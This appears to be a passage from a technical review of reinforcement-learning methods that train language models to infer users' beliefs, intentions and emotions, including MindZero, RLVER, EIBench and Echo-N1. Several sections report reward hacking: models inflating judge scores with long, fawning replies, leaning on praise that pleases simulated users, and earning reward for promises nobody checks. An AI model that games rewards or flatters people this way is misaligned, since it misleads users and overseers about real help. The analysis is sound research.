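| Household, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8% | 77.8% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3% | 76.2% | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Household, Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 72.7% | 2.3% | 19.1% |

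Guessing would get half of the questions right, so all of the models did worse than chance before training. This makes the reported 1.7–2.5× improvement look bigger than it is. The gains are still large when measured from 50%, especially in the grid world, where the best competitor without this training, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 83.7%.

The household questions come from MMToM-QA, one of the datasets that passed the shortcut audit by Zhong and colleagues. AutoToM has the best result on it, answering 80.2% of questions correctly with Gemini 3 Flash. It runs the Bayesian calculation explicitly for each question instead of training a model to approximate it. This takes many calls to a language model, which makes it too slow to help someone in real time. The best MindZero model has three billion parameters, generates one short answer per question, and scores within a few points of AutoToM.

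The assistance results in the grid world are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup, because their guesses about the goal kept changing and the helper kept changing direction. However, MindZero's prompt included the fact that the person always fetches the nearer of the two objects first, which is how the researchers had programmed the simulated person. The untrained models didn't get this hint, and it probably accounts for some of MindZero's lead.

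In the household setting, Gemini 3 Flash achieved a 17.7% speedup, close to MindZero's best. Llama-3.2-3B was the exception among the trained models and barely improved. It couldn't write its hypotheses in the required format, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on samples from an untrained 8B model. They suspect it also learned that model's poor guesses.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the simulated person with 12 university students, who each did four household tasks in a simulated apartment on a computer. The untrained Qwen3-4B sped them up by 2.6% on average, the version trained with MindZero by 19.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%. The trained version beat the untrained one on all four tasks. The difference between MindZero and Gemini was not statistically significant, but a study with four tasks could hardly have detected one, because MindZero's speedup ranged from 7.6% to 37.5%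 across tasks.

This is the best evidence in the study because the students were not following a planner. However, the researchers assigned the students' goals from a short list. MindZero's household prompt allows five kinds of task and eleven kinds of object. Someone talking to an assistant can want almost anything, and no planning program can list the sentences that a person with a given goal might say. The results show that this reward works in grid worlds and household tasks, which are very different from open dialogue.

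### When several mental states fit the same behavior

A person's behavior is often not enough to determine what they think. Someone who walks past the fridge may not be hungry, or may be hungry and believe the fridge is empty. Actions depend on both beliefs and desires, so a different guess about the belief can usually explain the same action if the guess about the desire changes too.

If two hypotheses predict the actions equally well, only their priors can separate them. For example, several beliefs about what is wrong could explain the Python user's request to reinstall the package equally well. In such cases, the reward would train the model to copy the prior, which in an open domain would have to come from another language model's estimate of what users usually believe.

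That may be right when there is no other evidence. But the observed behavior then no longer serves as a check, and the model learns to agree with another model in the very cases where understanding the individual user would matter most.

Errors in the likelihoods cause a similar problem. Suppose the true likelihoods in the block example are 0.5 and 0.1, but the estimator gives 0.3 for both. The correct answer of 5/6 and 1/6 then gets a reward of −1.45, while an even split gets −1.20. Training would push the model away from the correct answer, and more training would make it fit the estimator's error more closely.

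The grid world hides this problem because planning programs generate both the simulated person's moves and the likelihoods. Real people get distracted, take detours and change their minds, and an estimator built around efficient behavior could count a detour as evidence of a different goal. The household experiments are more reassuring on this point because their estimator was a language model with no access to the simulated person's planner.

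Observing a person for longer often makes their goal easier to infer. In both of MindZero's settings, the model's guesses about the goal became more accurate as the task went on. For example, someone who takes out a second plate is probably not making a snack for one. In a conversation, an assistant can also ask the person about their goal.

### A reward for learning about the user

Ordinary RLHF for conversations often gives a single reward at the end, which makes it hard for a model to learn that a question in the second turn was useful. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus at every turn for reducing uncertainty about the user.

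The bonus depends on a user model, which reads the conversation so far and gives a probability for each type of user. In one of their two settings, for example, a teacher talks to students with different learning styles. If b(u) is the probability that the user model gives to the user's actual type u, the bonus in its simplest form is

bonus for a turn = b(u) after the turn − b(u) before the turn

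Suppose there are two types of student, one who learns best from lectures and one who prefers hands-on activities. The user model starts by giving each type a probability of 50%. The teacher asks a question, and the student's reply raises the probability of the correct type to 80%, so the reward for that turn is 0.3. If the next turn raises it to 90%, the reward is 0.1. Small talk that reveals nothing about the student's type gets a reward of 0.

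Unlike MindZero's reward, this bonus depends on the student's true type, which the training program has because the students are simulated. A version that rewarded the user model only for becoming more certain would not need the true type, but it would reward certainty about the wrong type just as much.

Adding a bonus can also change which policy is best. Over a whole conversation, the bonuses add up to the final probability minus the starting one, which is 0.4 in the example. A teacher who learned more about the student but taught slightly worse could therefore earn a higher total reward.

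A standard technique called potential-based shaping avoids this. It treats b(u) as a "potential" Φ and gives each turn a bonus of

γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The potential is set to zero once the conversation is over. With no discounting, the example now earns 0.3 and 0.1, and then loses 0.9 at the end, for a total of −0.5. A conversation that reveals nothing earns zero at every turn and loses 0.5 at the end, so its total is also −0.5. In general, the discounted total is always −Φ(start), whatever the model does.

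So the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential goes to zero at the end. If it doesn't, the model keeps a net reward for finding out about the user. Even when the best policy is unchanged, the bonus can be useful, because it gives earlier feedback on which turns were informative and may help training find a good policy faster.

Wan and colleagues report that their method significantly increased personalization in a conversational task that involved recommending exercise. In the teaching task, it generalized better than standard multi-turn RLHF, and conversation quality did not drop in either task. These results are encouraging for a reward for finding things out. But a "type" such as a learning style is much coarser than a belief, so a model can identify a hands-on learner without detecting what that student has misunderstood.

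MindZero's trained model only explains what it observes. But in a live conversation, the teacher's messages influence what the student says next, so the teacher could also raise its reward by making the student easier to predict.

### Predicting what people say next

One way to remove that influence is to use past conversations. The model reads the first few lines and predicts the next one, which a person wrote. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) used this setup in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* to compare two rewards.

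They trained Qwen2.5-3B on DailyDialog, about 13,000 short conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. The first reward came from a judge model, which compared Qwen's reply with the real one. It gave up to 1 point for having the same meaning and up to 1 for including all the same information. The second reward was the log-probability that Qwen gave to the real reply. They tried each reward with and without letting Qwen reason first.

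Without reasoning, maximizing the log-probability is just supervised fine-tuning. With reasoning, there is a complication, because the probability of the real reply y now depends on which chain of thought z the model happens to write after reading the conversation x. The quantity to maximize would be the log of the average probability over all possible thoughts, which is unstable to optimize directly. Gandhi and colleagues use a lower bound instead:

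log E[ p(y | x, z) ] ≥ E[ log p(y | x, z) ]

Suppose the model has two equally likely thoughts, and the real reply has a probability of 0.2 after one and 0.002 after the other. The left side is log 0.101, or −2.29. The right side is the average of −1.61 and −6.21, or −3.91. It is lower because the bound heavily penalizes thoughts that make the real reply very unlikely.

Training then samples 16 thoughts for each conversation and makes a thought more likely if the real reply was more probable after it than after the others. At the same time, it makes the real reply more likely after each thought. Nobody has to specify what a good thought looks like, so the model can reason about the speaker's feelings or anything else that helps it predict the reply.

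The researchers measured the log-probability of real replies in conversations outside the training data. They also showed two people 100 conversations per model, each with the model's reply and the real one, and asked which they preferred without telling them which was which. A score of 50% would mean that people liked the model's replies as much as the real ones.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Wins against the real reply |
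|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the untrained model typically gave each token of the real reply a probability of about 3%. Log-probability training raised this to 18% without reasoning and 29% with it.

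The judge's scores rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, even as the real replies became less likely. The models had learned to write long, overly polite messages that repeated details from the conversation, asked needless questions or offered several possible replies in parentheses. A longer message is more likely to include whatever the real one contained. When the researchers added a reward based on length to stop this, the models learned other ways to inflate their scores.

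Gandhi and colleagues don't report judge scores for the models trained on log-probability. Their results show that a rising judge score can come with much worse predictions, but not whether better predictions would raise or lower the score. The judge was also a small model, the same size as the model being trained, and Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool with the same tricks.

The −10.2 may also overstate the damage. A model that has planned a specific reply in its reasoning will give a low probability to every other reply, including good ones. Still, the judge-trained models won no comparisons with the real replies, so they had clearly become worse at sounding like people.

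It is less clear that the log-probability models had become better at understanding people. In one conversation, a child tells their mother about feeling ill. The model trained with reasoning has the mother offer to call the doctor and stay home, while the one trained without it has her suggest that the child go to the doctor. The first reply shows a better grasp of what a mother would want. But this is one example, chosen by the researchers, and the two models' win rates differ by only 2.5 points, which is well within chance for 100 conversations.

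Much of the improvement could also come from style. An instruction-tuned model tends to write long, helpful paragraphs, while DailyDialog's speakers use a sentence or two. Learning to be brief would make the real replies much more probable without any insight into the speakers. Most of the gain from training with reasoning came in the first 100 steps, which is what one would expect if the model was mainly learning how people in this dataset talk. The model also has no information about the speakers beyond the conversation so far, so it learns what people in general would say. Gandhi and colleagues suggest addressing this by training on a particular person's conversations.

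In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to risky choices. They used outcome-based rewards to train models to write out reasoning that explains people's choices, and report strong predictions and high-quality explanations. But a prediction can be right even if the explanation is wrong. Someone who turns down a gamble may dislike risk or may have misjudged the odds, and a model that gives either reason will predict the same choice.

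### A learned model of the user

*Dream to Chat* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamCUB, a system that brings explicit inference of the user's mental state back into training. It trains a second model, called a dialogue world model, to stand in for the user. This model infers the user's emotion, sentiment and intention, predicts what the user will say next, and scores the assistant's replies. The system can then train the assistant on generated continuations of a conversation as well as recorded ones.

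In one example, a user hears that someone witnessed a robbery and asks, "Are you serious?" The world model labels the user as surprised and somewhat negative. After the assistant says it was at the scene, the world model predicts that the user will ask, "What went down?" The user actually asked, "What happened?"

The assistant's reward comes from the part of the world model that scores replies. Zhao and colleagues trained this part to score the dataset's own replies higher than model-generated ones. Its input includes the inferred emotion, sentiment and intention as well as the conversation, so these inferences affect the reward, but they are not what it measures. If the world model wrongly infers that a user is cheerful, replies that suit a cheerful user may score well.

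On DailyDialog, the full DreamCUB system identified the user's emotion correctly 88.05% of the time, compared with 83.48% for the best system that used only supervised fine-tuning. Macro-F1, which gives each of the seven emotion labels the same weight, is a better measure here than accuracy. If 83% of the lines were labeled "no emotion", a model that always gave that answer would be right 83% of the time but would score only about 13% on macro-F1. The fine-tuned system scored 15.60% on macro-F1 and DreamCUB scored 50.88%, so DreamCUB seems to have learned to tell emotions apart.

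The researchers removed the inferred mental state from different parts of the system to see where it helps. They measured reply quality with BLEU-2, which counts the short word sequences a reply shares with the real one.

| Version | Emotion macro-F1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.88% | 11.65 |
| No mental state in the scoring of replies | 48.43% | 11.04 |
| No mental state in predicting the user's next line | 41.36% | 6.16 |
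| No world model | 43.36% | 4.96 |

The mental state helps a lot in predicting what the user will say but hardly at all in scoring replies. This fits the idea behind all of these methods, that guesses about someone's mind are useful because they help predict behavior. It also suggests that DreamCUB benefits mostly from practice with a more realistic imagined user, and little from a reward that takes the user's feelings into account.

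But BLEU-2 doesn't measure whether the replies were good for the user. In a hotel booking from the dataset, the guest asks the price and the real clerk says $308 a night. DreamCUB correctly detects surprise but quotes $458. People who rated replies in emotional-support conversations preferred DreamCUB overall, giving it 3.98 for satisfaction against 3.65 for the next best system. It came first on every criterion except emotion.

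DreamCUB also depends on labels. Its world model learned from datasets in which annotators had marked the emotion in each text, and an annotator can only judge how a text reads. If someone writes "I'm fine" while furious, the annotator will probably mark them as calm, and a model that learns from such labels will learn to make the same mistake.

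## Rewards from judges and simulated users during a conversation

Old conversations can train a model to predict people because they record what people actually said. When a model is learning to hold a conversation, it writes new replies that nobody has answered yet. Designers therefore usually use a second language model, which either grades the reply as a judge or plays the user and reports how the user feels about the reply.

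### Grading the inference and the solution

The training that Ruan and colleagues ran alongside BASIS uses grades. Each example contains a user's request, what the user has observed, and a history of three to ten turns in which the user keeps trying to fix the wrong problem. A language model wrote these histories in advance, with instructions to keep the user convinced of the mistaken belief even when the fixes fail. Qwen3-8B, the model in training, then writes down what the user believes, describes the user's background and preferences (the profile), and proposes a solution. Its reward is

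r = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × profile + 0.4 × solution

Since the history is fixed, the model can't raise its reward by steering the user, but it also gets no practice at asking questions.

In the benchmark, two other models grade the answers. Gemini 3 Flash turns the facts of each scenario into a checklist of yes/no statements, such as whether the answer tells the Python user to switch environments. Qwen3.8-27B then marks each item 1 or 0, and the score for each part is the share of items the answer satisfies. The training rewards cover the same parts, but Ruan and colleagues don't name the model that graded answers during training.

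The benchmark's judge was compared with people on 300 answers. The judge and the people gave the same score 87% of the time for belief, 86% for profile and 83% for solution. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts near misses as partly right, was between 0.83 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the people were following the same checklists as the judge. The comparison therefore shows that the judge applies a checklist much as a person would, but it did not test whether the checklists describe good help.

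### What the weights reward

Suppose the model answers the Python user four times, always in the right format, and each part is either fully right or fully wrong.

| Answer | Belief | Profile | Solution | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the user and switches environments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Understands the user but reinstalls the package | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
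| Misreads the user but switches environments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Misreads the user and reinstalls the package | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

Training makes the useless second answer slightly more likely and the third, which solves the problem, slightly less likely. These cases are extreme, because part of the belief score depends on noticing that the belief is wrong, and a model that notices will rarely go on to reinstall the package. But the same trade-off applies to smaller differences. A 10-point drop in the solution score lowers the reward by 0.04, and a 16-point rise in the belief score offsets it.

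Rewarding inference still makes sense because a reward for solutions alone would often be near zero for every answer in a group, and the model would learn little from GRPO. Without any history, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 8 to 17 on solutions in the three domains that supplied training data. The belief and profile scores give GRPO other differences between answers to learn from. However, they reward literal theory of mind in the hope of getting the functional kind. Ruan and colleagues report no run with the solution reward alone, so it is hard to know how much the other two parts contributed.

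The trained model improved on all three parts. The table gives scores out of 100 with ten turns of history.

| Domain | Solution before | Solution after | Belief before | Belief after | Profile before | Profile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 25.7 | 33.7 | 41.3 | 49.4 | 22.1 | 28.8 |
| Preferences | 47.5 | 58.3 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Education | 28.5 | 38.7 | 23.8 | 37.8 | 15.1 | 19.2 |

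The solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points here, but by only 3 to 6 points when the model saw no history. The model may have learned to use evidence about the user, but the second stage of training used only long histories, which could also explain the difference. The gains remained when the researchers repeated the evaluation five times, and scores also rose on cultural misunderstandings, a fourth domain with no training data. The trained model is still far from good, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 68.0 on the software solutions without any of this training.

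One software example suggests what training changed. A developer's web application can connect to a database but a command-line tool can't, and the developer blames how the security certificate paths are written. Both the untrained and the trained model described this belief correctly. The untrained model adopted it and recommended rewriting the paths. The trained model worked out that the certificate settings never reached the command-line tool, and recommended passing them to it. The researchers chose this pair of answers for its clear contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it is the right kind of improvement, because the trained model kept track of the developer's belief without adopting it.

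### A simulated user with a mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on live conversations with simulated users who, unlike the user in BASIS, react to what the model says. The reward was each user's mood at the end of the conversation. RLVER comes from Tencent and builds on SAGE, an earlier framework for testing models with simulated users.

Each user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. There are eight kinds of hidden intention. One user wants sincere praise for something they did, for example, while another wants a critical analysis of what went wrong. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. By default, the language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, and after each reply it goes through these steps:

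1. It analyzes what the reply is trying to express.
2. It checks whether the reply fits the user's goal and hidden intention.
3. It writes out the user's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
4. It chooses a change in emotion between −10 and 10, which the program adds to a running score from 0 to 100.
5. It writes the user's next message in a tone that suits the new score. The message can hint at what the user wants but must not reveal the hidden intention.

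The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 and the user says a happy goodbye, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns (eight, according to the appendix). The reward is the final score divided by 100.

Suppose a user worked late for weeks to rescue a project and then watched a colleague take the credit. The user's hidden intention is to hear praise for that work, and the score starts at 50. The model first offers tips for talking to the manager, and the score drops by 6. A generic "I'm here for you" raises it by 1. Then the model points out how much the user did to save the project, which adds 9. The final score is 54, so the reward is 0.54. A model that had guessed the intention from the start would have earned more, so the reward could teach a model to infer what people want.

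### Results with PPO, GRPO and written reasoning

Wang and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using PPO or GRPO, with or without written reasoning before each reply. In the table, a conversation is a success if it ended with the highest possible emotion score and a failure if it ended with a score below 10.

| Training | Written reasoning | Score | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
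| None | – | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 and was among the strongest models at the time. The gains were smaller in casual chat. Math, coding and instruction-following scores fell slightly at most, and some rose.

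Written reasoning helped with both algorithms, though much more with PPO. A separate judge model rated the PPO version with reasoning higher than the one without it for empathy and insight, but lower for practical suggestions. However, the prompt used without reasoning also stated that natural replies are usually brief and casual and use interjections. That instruction could account for some of the 17.5-point gap under PPO.

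The comparison between PPO and GRPO is even less settled. PPO has the highest score in the table, but GRPO with reasoning peaked higher than PPO with reasoning (83.8 versus 79.7) on 30 test conversations that the researchers tracked during training. With so few conversations, a gap of several points could easily be noise. All four versions clearly became much better at pleasing this simulated user.

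### Is the emotion score verifiable?

Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" and describe the score as deterministic, but these terms apply only to the arithmetic. Given the changes −6, +1 and +9, anyone can check that a score of 50 becomes 54. A language model chose those changes after reading a persona and estimating how that person would feel. No fixed rule turns "I'm here for you" into +1, so the emotion score is closer to a judge's verdict with written reasons.

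It matters more that DeepSeek-V3 plays the user in both training and testing. Although the test scenarios are new, the user model's biases are the same. If DeepSeek-V3 scores some kind of sympathetic phrase too highly, the policy can learn to use it and get a higher empathy score on the test. SAGE's emotion scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. These correlations are some reason to trust the scores as a test, but they might not hold once a model is trained to maximize the score.

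Wang and colleagues give several reasons to expect less reward hacking than usual:

- The score comes with written reasons, so researchers can inspect it more easily than the output of an ordinary reward model.
- The simulated users vary a lot, so no single trick should please them all.
- The models with reasoning didn't earn their scores just by writing more. For most of the training, the GRPO version with reasoning wrote less than the one without it.
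- The mix of strategies changed. Praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare but began to raise the user's mood instead of lowering it.

The first three points are fair, although a readable reason can still be a bad one, and length is only one of many possible tricks.

The change in strategies is a reason for concern. In half of the training scenarios, the hidden intention is to get advice, to analyze the situation or other people's motives, or to reflect on one's own part in it. A model that had learned to detect these intentions should analyze problems often. Yet the trained models rarely offered advice or analysis, while praise and empathy rose. This is what one would expect if warmth worked on nearly all the simulated users, but it isn't decisive, because a judge model labeled the strategies and may not have counted a good question that prompts reflection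 as analysis.

In another experiment with a similar result, the researchers built a more demanding simulated user, who reveals less and responds well only when the model addresses the user's goal. They describe the ordinary simulated user as more receptive, and say that general encouragement can please it even when the reply misses the goal. The best model's score fell from 79.2 with the ordinary users to 59.6 with the demanding ones. That is still far higher than an untrained model would probably score, so the model had learned more than how to flatter receptive users, but a good part of its original score depended on users who were easy to please.

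Training on the demanding users didn't fix this. The resulting model scored 44.7 with them, and the version without reasoning scored 25.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that users who rarely respond well give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, the designer faces an awkward choice, because the alternative is users who reward almost any kindness.

### Credit for each reply

RLVER gives each conversation a single reward. In the example about the late nights, the unwelcome tips and the well-aimed praise both receive 0.54, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the simulated user's reaction to each reply as well as the final result.

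The simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for its relationship with the model, which amounts to trust. The 2,222 scenarios, 2,009 of them for training, cover more than comforting people. In *support* scenarios, the user is upset about something outside the conversation. In *repair* scenarios, the model has made a mistake and must win back trust. In *charm* scenarios, the model gets to know a stranger. In *defense* scenarios, it has to hold a boundary under pressure, such as when a customer demands a refund after the deadline.

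The final reward measures improvement. Each scenario has a starting state, a realistic good ending and a clear failure, worth 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Suppose the customer starts with an anger score of 75 and a trust score of 15, and a good ending would be 45 and 50. If the conversation ends at 60 and 36, the customer has covered half of the distance on anger and 60% of it on trust, so the reward is their average, 0.55. RLVER's reward would be the same for a final mood of 60 whether the user began furious or only slightly annoyed. GRPO compares conversations that share a starting point, so measuring improvement matters more for comparing scenarios than for training on any one of them.

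To assign credit, the program first gives each reply a step reward:

step reward = (drop in negative emotion + rise in trust) / 200

It then adjusts the conversation's ordinary GRPO advantage:

advantage of a reply = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (step reward − average step reward)

Here is how this works for a conversation with three replies and an overall advantage of 0.5.

| Reply | Drop in anger | Rise in trust | Step reward | Advantage |
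|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what went wrong | 6 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Repeats the refund policy | −4 | −2 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Offers a partial credit | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The conversation as a whole went better than average, so plain GRPO would make all three replies more likely, including the one that annoyed the customer. With turn-by-turn credit, that reply becomes less likely. The adjustments add up to zero because the formula subtracts the average step reward. Without that subtraction, a conversation that went well would get credit for every reply on top of the credit for its final result.

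Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user. Scores in the next table are final rewards multiplied by 100.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −22.4 | −21.4 |
| Trained without step rewards | −4.9 | −16.0 |
| Trained without subtracting the average | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| Full method | +22.4 | +0.2 |

These differences are large, and the step rewards matter most. The best of the 15 existing models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged +23.0, about the same as the trained 8B model. A 32B model trained the same way reached +28.7.

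All 15 existing models scored below zero on defense, so on average they left the user worse off. The trained 8B model scored only about zero. In one refund case, the untrained model repeated the policy almost word for word until the customer was angrier than at the start. The trained model found out that the customer's real complaint was a missing feature, and promised to request a fix and apply a credit. This is better service if the model can do both. But the simulated customer's mood responds to the promise, and the reward doesn't measure whether anyone keeps it.

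Per-reply rewards can also penalize the right reply when the user dislikes it at first, as with bad news or a correction. A final reward partly avoids this risk. If the reply lowers the user's mood now but makes a better ending possible later, the final reward has to offset the per-reply penalty.

### Checking simulated users against other models and people

Unlike RLVER's main results, EIBench's include a test with a different simulated user. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, the trained 8B model scored +16.6, up from −23.7 before training. Most of the gain remained, with a larger drop in the support and charm scenarios, where the score depends more on which replies the simulator rates as warm.

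Each simulator also ranks its own model higher than the other simulator does. Qwen3-Max ranks third of 15 when it simulates the user, and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks second under its own scoring and tenth under Qwen3-Max's. This is good evidence that a simulator's bias can change a score a lot, and it makes RLVER's use of a single model for both training and testing look like a more serious problem. Without the two self-scored models, the rankings agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

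Another comparison suggests that much of RLVER's rise depended on training and testing with the same simulator. On SAGE, which uses DeepSeek-V3 to simulate the user, the 8B model trained on EIBench rose from 16.3 to 28.7. RLVER's model, which trained with that simulator, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The base models, training methods and scenarios all differ, and only a quarter of EIBench's training is about support, so the simulator can't explain the whole gap. But if training on EIBench had taught the model a general skill at comforting people, its score would probably have risen by more than 12 points.

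Zhu and colleagues also compared the simulators with people. They had 42 annotators play the user with two anonymous models at once and pick the better one, which produced 4,416 comparisons. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. People ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash first and second, while Qwen3-Max had ranked them fourth and eighth. The researchers suggest that people liked that the Gemini models took the user's side, with phrases like "let's figure this out together".

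The correlations are respectable, and a sample of real people playing assigned roles is much better than none. However, the comparisons covered only the 15 existing models, none trained on EIBench's reward. The results support using the simulator to rank ordinary models, but we can't tell from them whether people would notice the 45-point improvement.

### Learned judges of empathy and human-likeness

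In simulated-user setups like RLVER's, the same language model plays the user and scores the reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Echo-N1* because the actor and the scorer could collude. They built separate reward models that grade single replies, given the conversation so far. The total reward is the sum of a human-likeness reward and an empathy reward.

The human-likeness reward is 1 if a judge model classifies the reply as probably written by a person, and 0 otherwise. General-purpose models were no better than guessing at this task. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model were right between 42% and 51% of the time. When the researchers used a general-purpose judge in training, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They therefore trained two judges of their own and kept some of the strange replies as an extra test set of "hard negatives".

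| Judge | Ordinary test | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Sees the whole conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Although the first judge had better numbers, training with it led to severe reward hacking, because a reply can sound natural and still make no sense in the conversation. The researchers found only the second judge usable, even though it missed more than two thirds of the hard negatives.

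The empathy reward addresses a different problem, which is that people want different kinds of sympathy. The judge first infers from the conversation what this user is like and needs, then compares the model's reply with a decent reference reply written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model earns 1 if its reply is better and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on the judge's theory of mind, and if the judge misreads the user, the model learns to write replies that suit the misreading.

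Zhang and colleagues compared their 32B empathy judge with WorldPM, a 72B reward model that gives each reply a single score. After both were trained on the same preferences, WorldPM picked the better reply in 98.0% of test cases and the empathy judge in 93.3%, although the judge was counted as correct only if it picked the better reply in both orders. On replies from an unfamiliar model, WorldPM scored 78.3% and the judge 69.0%. WorldPM was still a much worse reward for training. It scored longer replies higher, and the policy soon began writing longer and longer ones until it reached the maximum length. The better replies in the preference data were usually longer, so this bias had helped WorldPM pick the better reply on the test.

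Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the collapse from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous score with a win or loss also helped. When the researchers used their own judge, the reward rose steadily and they saw no collapse.

WorldPM's failure is a reason to be cautious about the agreement figures for the other judges too. A judge can match people's judgments on ordinary answers and still make errors that only appear when a model is trained against it over thousands of attempts. The kappa of 0.88 for BASIS and the correlation of 0.82 for EIBench are good signs, but neither was measured on answers from a model optimized for the reward.

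The finished model, Echo-N1, beat the Qwen3-32B it started from in 79.9% of comparisons on conversations that called for empathy. In longer conversations with simulated users, it met the researchers' standard for success in 14 of 30 scenarios, while the original model met it in none. That test separates the actor playing the user from the scorer, and the actor isn't shown the scoring criteria. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge in both evaluations, and it also wrote the reference replies and helped create the data that trained the empathy judge. Some of the improvement may therefore be a closer match to what Gemini rates as empathetic.

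## Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make an answer more likely only if the model sometimes writes it. If a model never correctly guesses what the user wants, rewarding correct guesses won't help. Many teams therefore fine-tune the model on example outputs before reinforcement learning, a step called a supervised warm start.

A warm start can teach the model to write in a format that the scoring program can read. It can also give the model a usable first policy, such as naming the user's belief before replying. Most importantly, it can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve the model.

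### How often a group contains both right and wrong answers

Under GRPO, a group of answers that all get the same reward teaches the model nothing. With eight rollouts per question, a right-or-wrong reward and a chance p of getting each answer right, the share of useful groups is

share of mixed groups = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance of a right answer | All eight wrong | All eight right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
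| 1% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| 6.7% | 57.6% | 0.0% | 42.4% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

At a 1% success rate, more than nine groups in ten are wasted. Larger groups help somewhat. With the 16 rollouts per group that Lu and colleagues used, about 15% of groups would be mixed.

Format alone can account for the difference between the 1% row and the 20% row. If a model picks the right answer 20% of the time but only one time in 20 puts it where the scoring program can find it, its measured success rate is 1%. A warm start that fixed the format would raise the share of mixed groups from 8% to 83% without improving the model's judgment. A separate format reward can also fix the format, but more slowly. It works because answers then differ in reward even when they are all wrong.

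The formula applies to each question separately, so applying it to an average success rate can be misleading. A model that always answers the same fifth of the questions correctly and always fails the rest has an average success rate of 20% but no mixed groups.

Low success rates are less of a problem for belief questions than for math. The 6.7% row corresponds to random guessing among Hi-ToM's 15 options, and on a two-option question, guessing produces a mix of right and wrong answers 99% of the time. But training on these mixes rewards lucky guesses. Models trained with rewards on a scale, like RLVER's mood score, need a warm start less because two conversations rarely end with exactly the same score.

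### Where the main studies started

Lu et al. and Zhong et al. skipped the warm start and applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Such models have had a lot of supervised training, so they can usually produce a readable answer from the start. Lu's team also helped them a little with the format by ending the prompt with the tag that opens the reasoning.

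RLVER is a borderline case because its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seems to have had only ordinary instruction tuning and no extra supervised stage. The paper reports that starting from a "modestly aligned checkpoint", trained on general conversation, gave stronger baselines and faster convergence. It stresses that the checkpoint's training data contained very little emotional or empathetic material. This makes the result easier to interpret, because if a model had first copied thousands of comforting replies, its warmth might come from them and not from the reward.

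Wang and colleagues also add a reward-weighted imitation loss during reinforcement learning, so some imitation continues throughout RLVER's training. This kind of loss generally trains a model to reproduce outputs, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. They use it, along with a term that favors varied output, to keep replies diverse and control their length.

### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

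In the study by Lu and colleagues, supervised training alone worked just as well as reinforcement learning, which would leave little reason to add the latter. They fine-tuned the same five models on the bare answers to the same 3,200 questions. On Hi-ToM, supervised training scored higher than reinforcement learning at every model size, by between 1.3 and 10.2 points. On the fourth-order questions, which neither method had trained on, it scored higher at three sizes and slightly lower at two. The pattern held with only 800 training questions.

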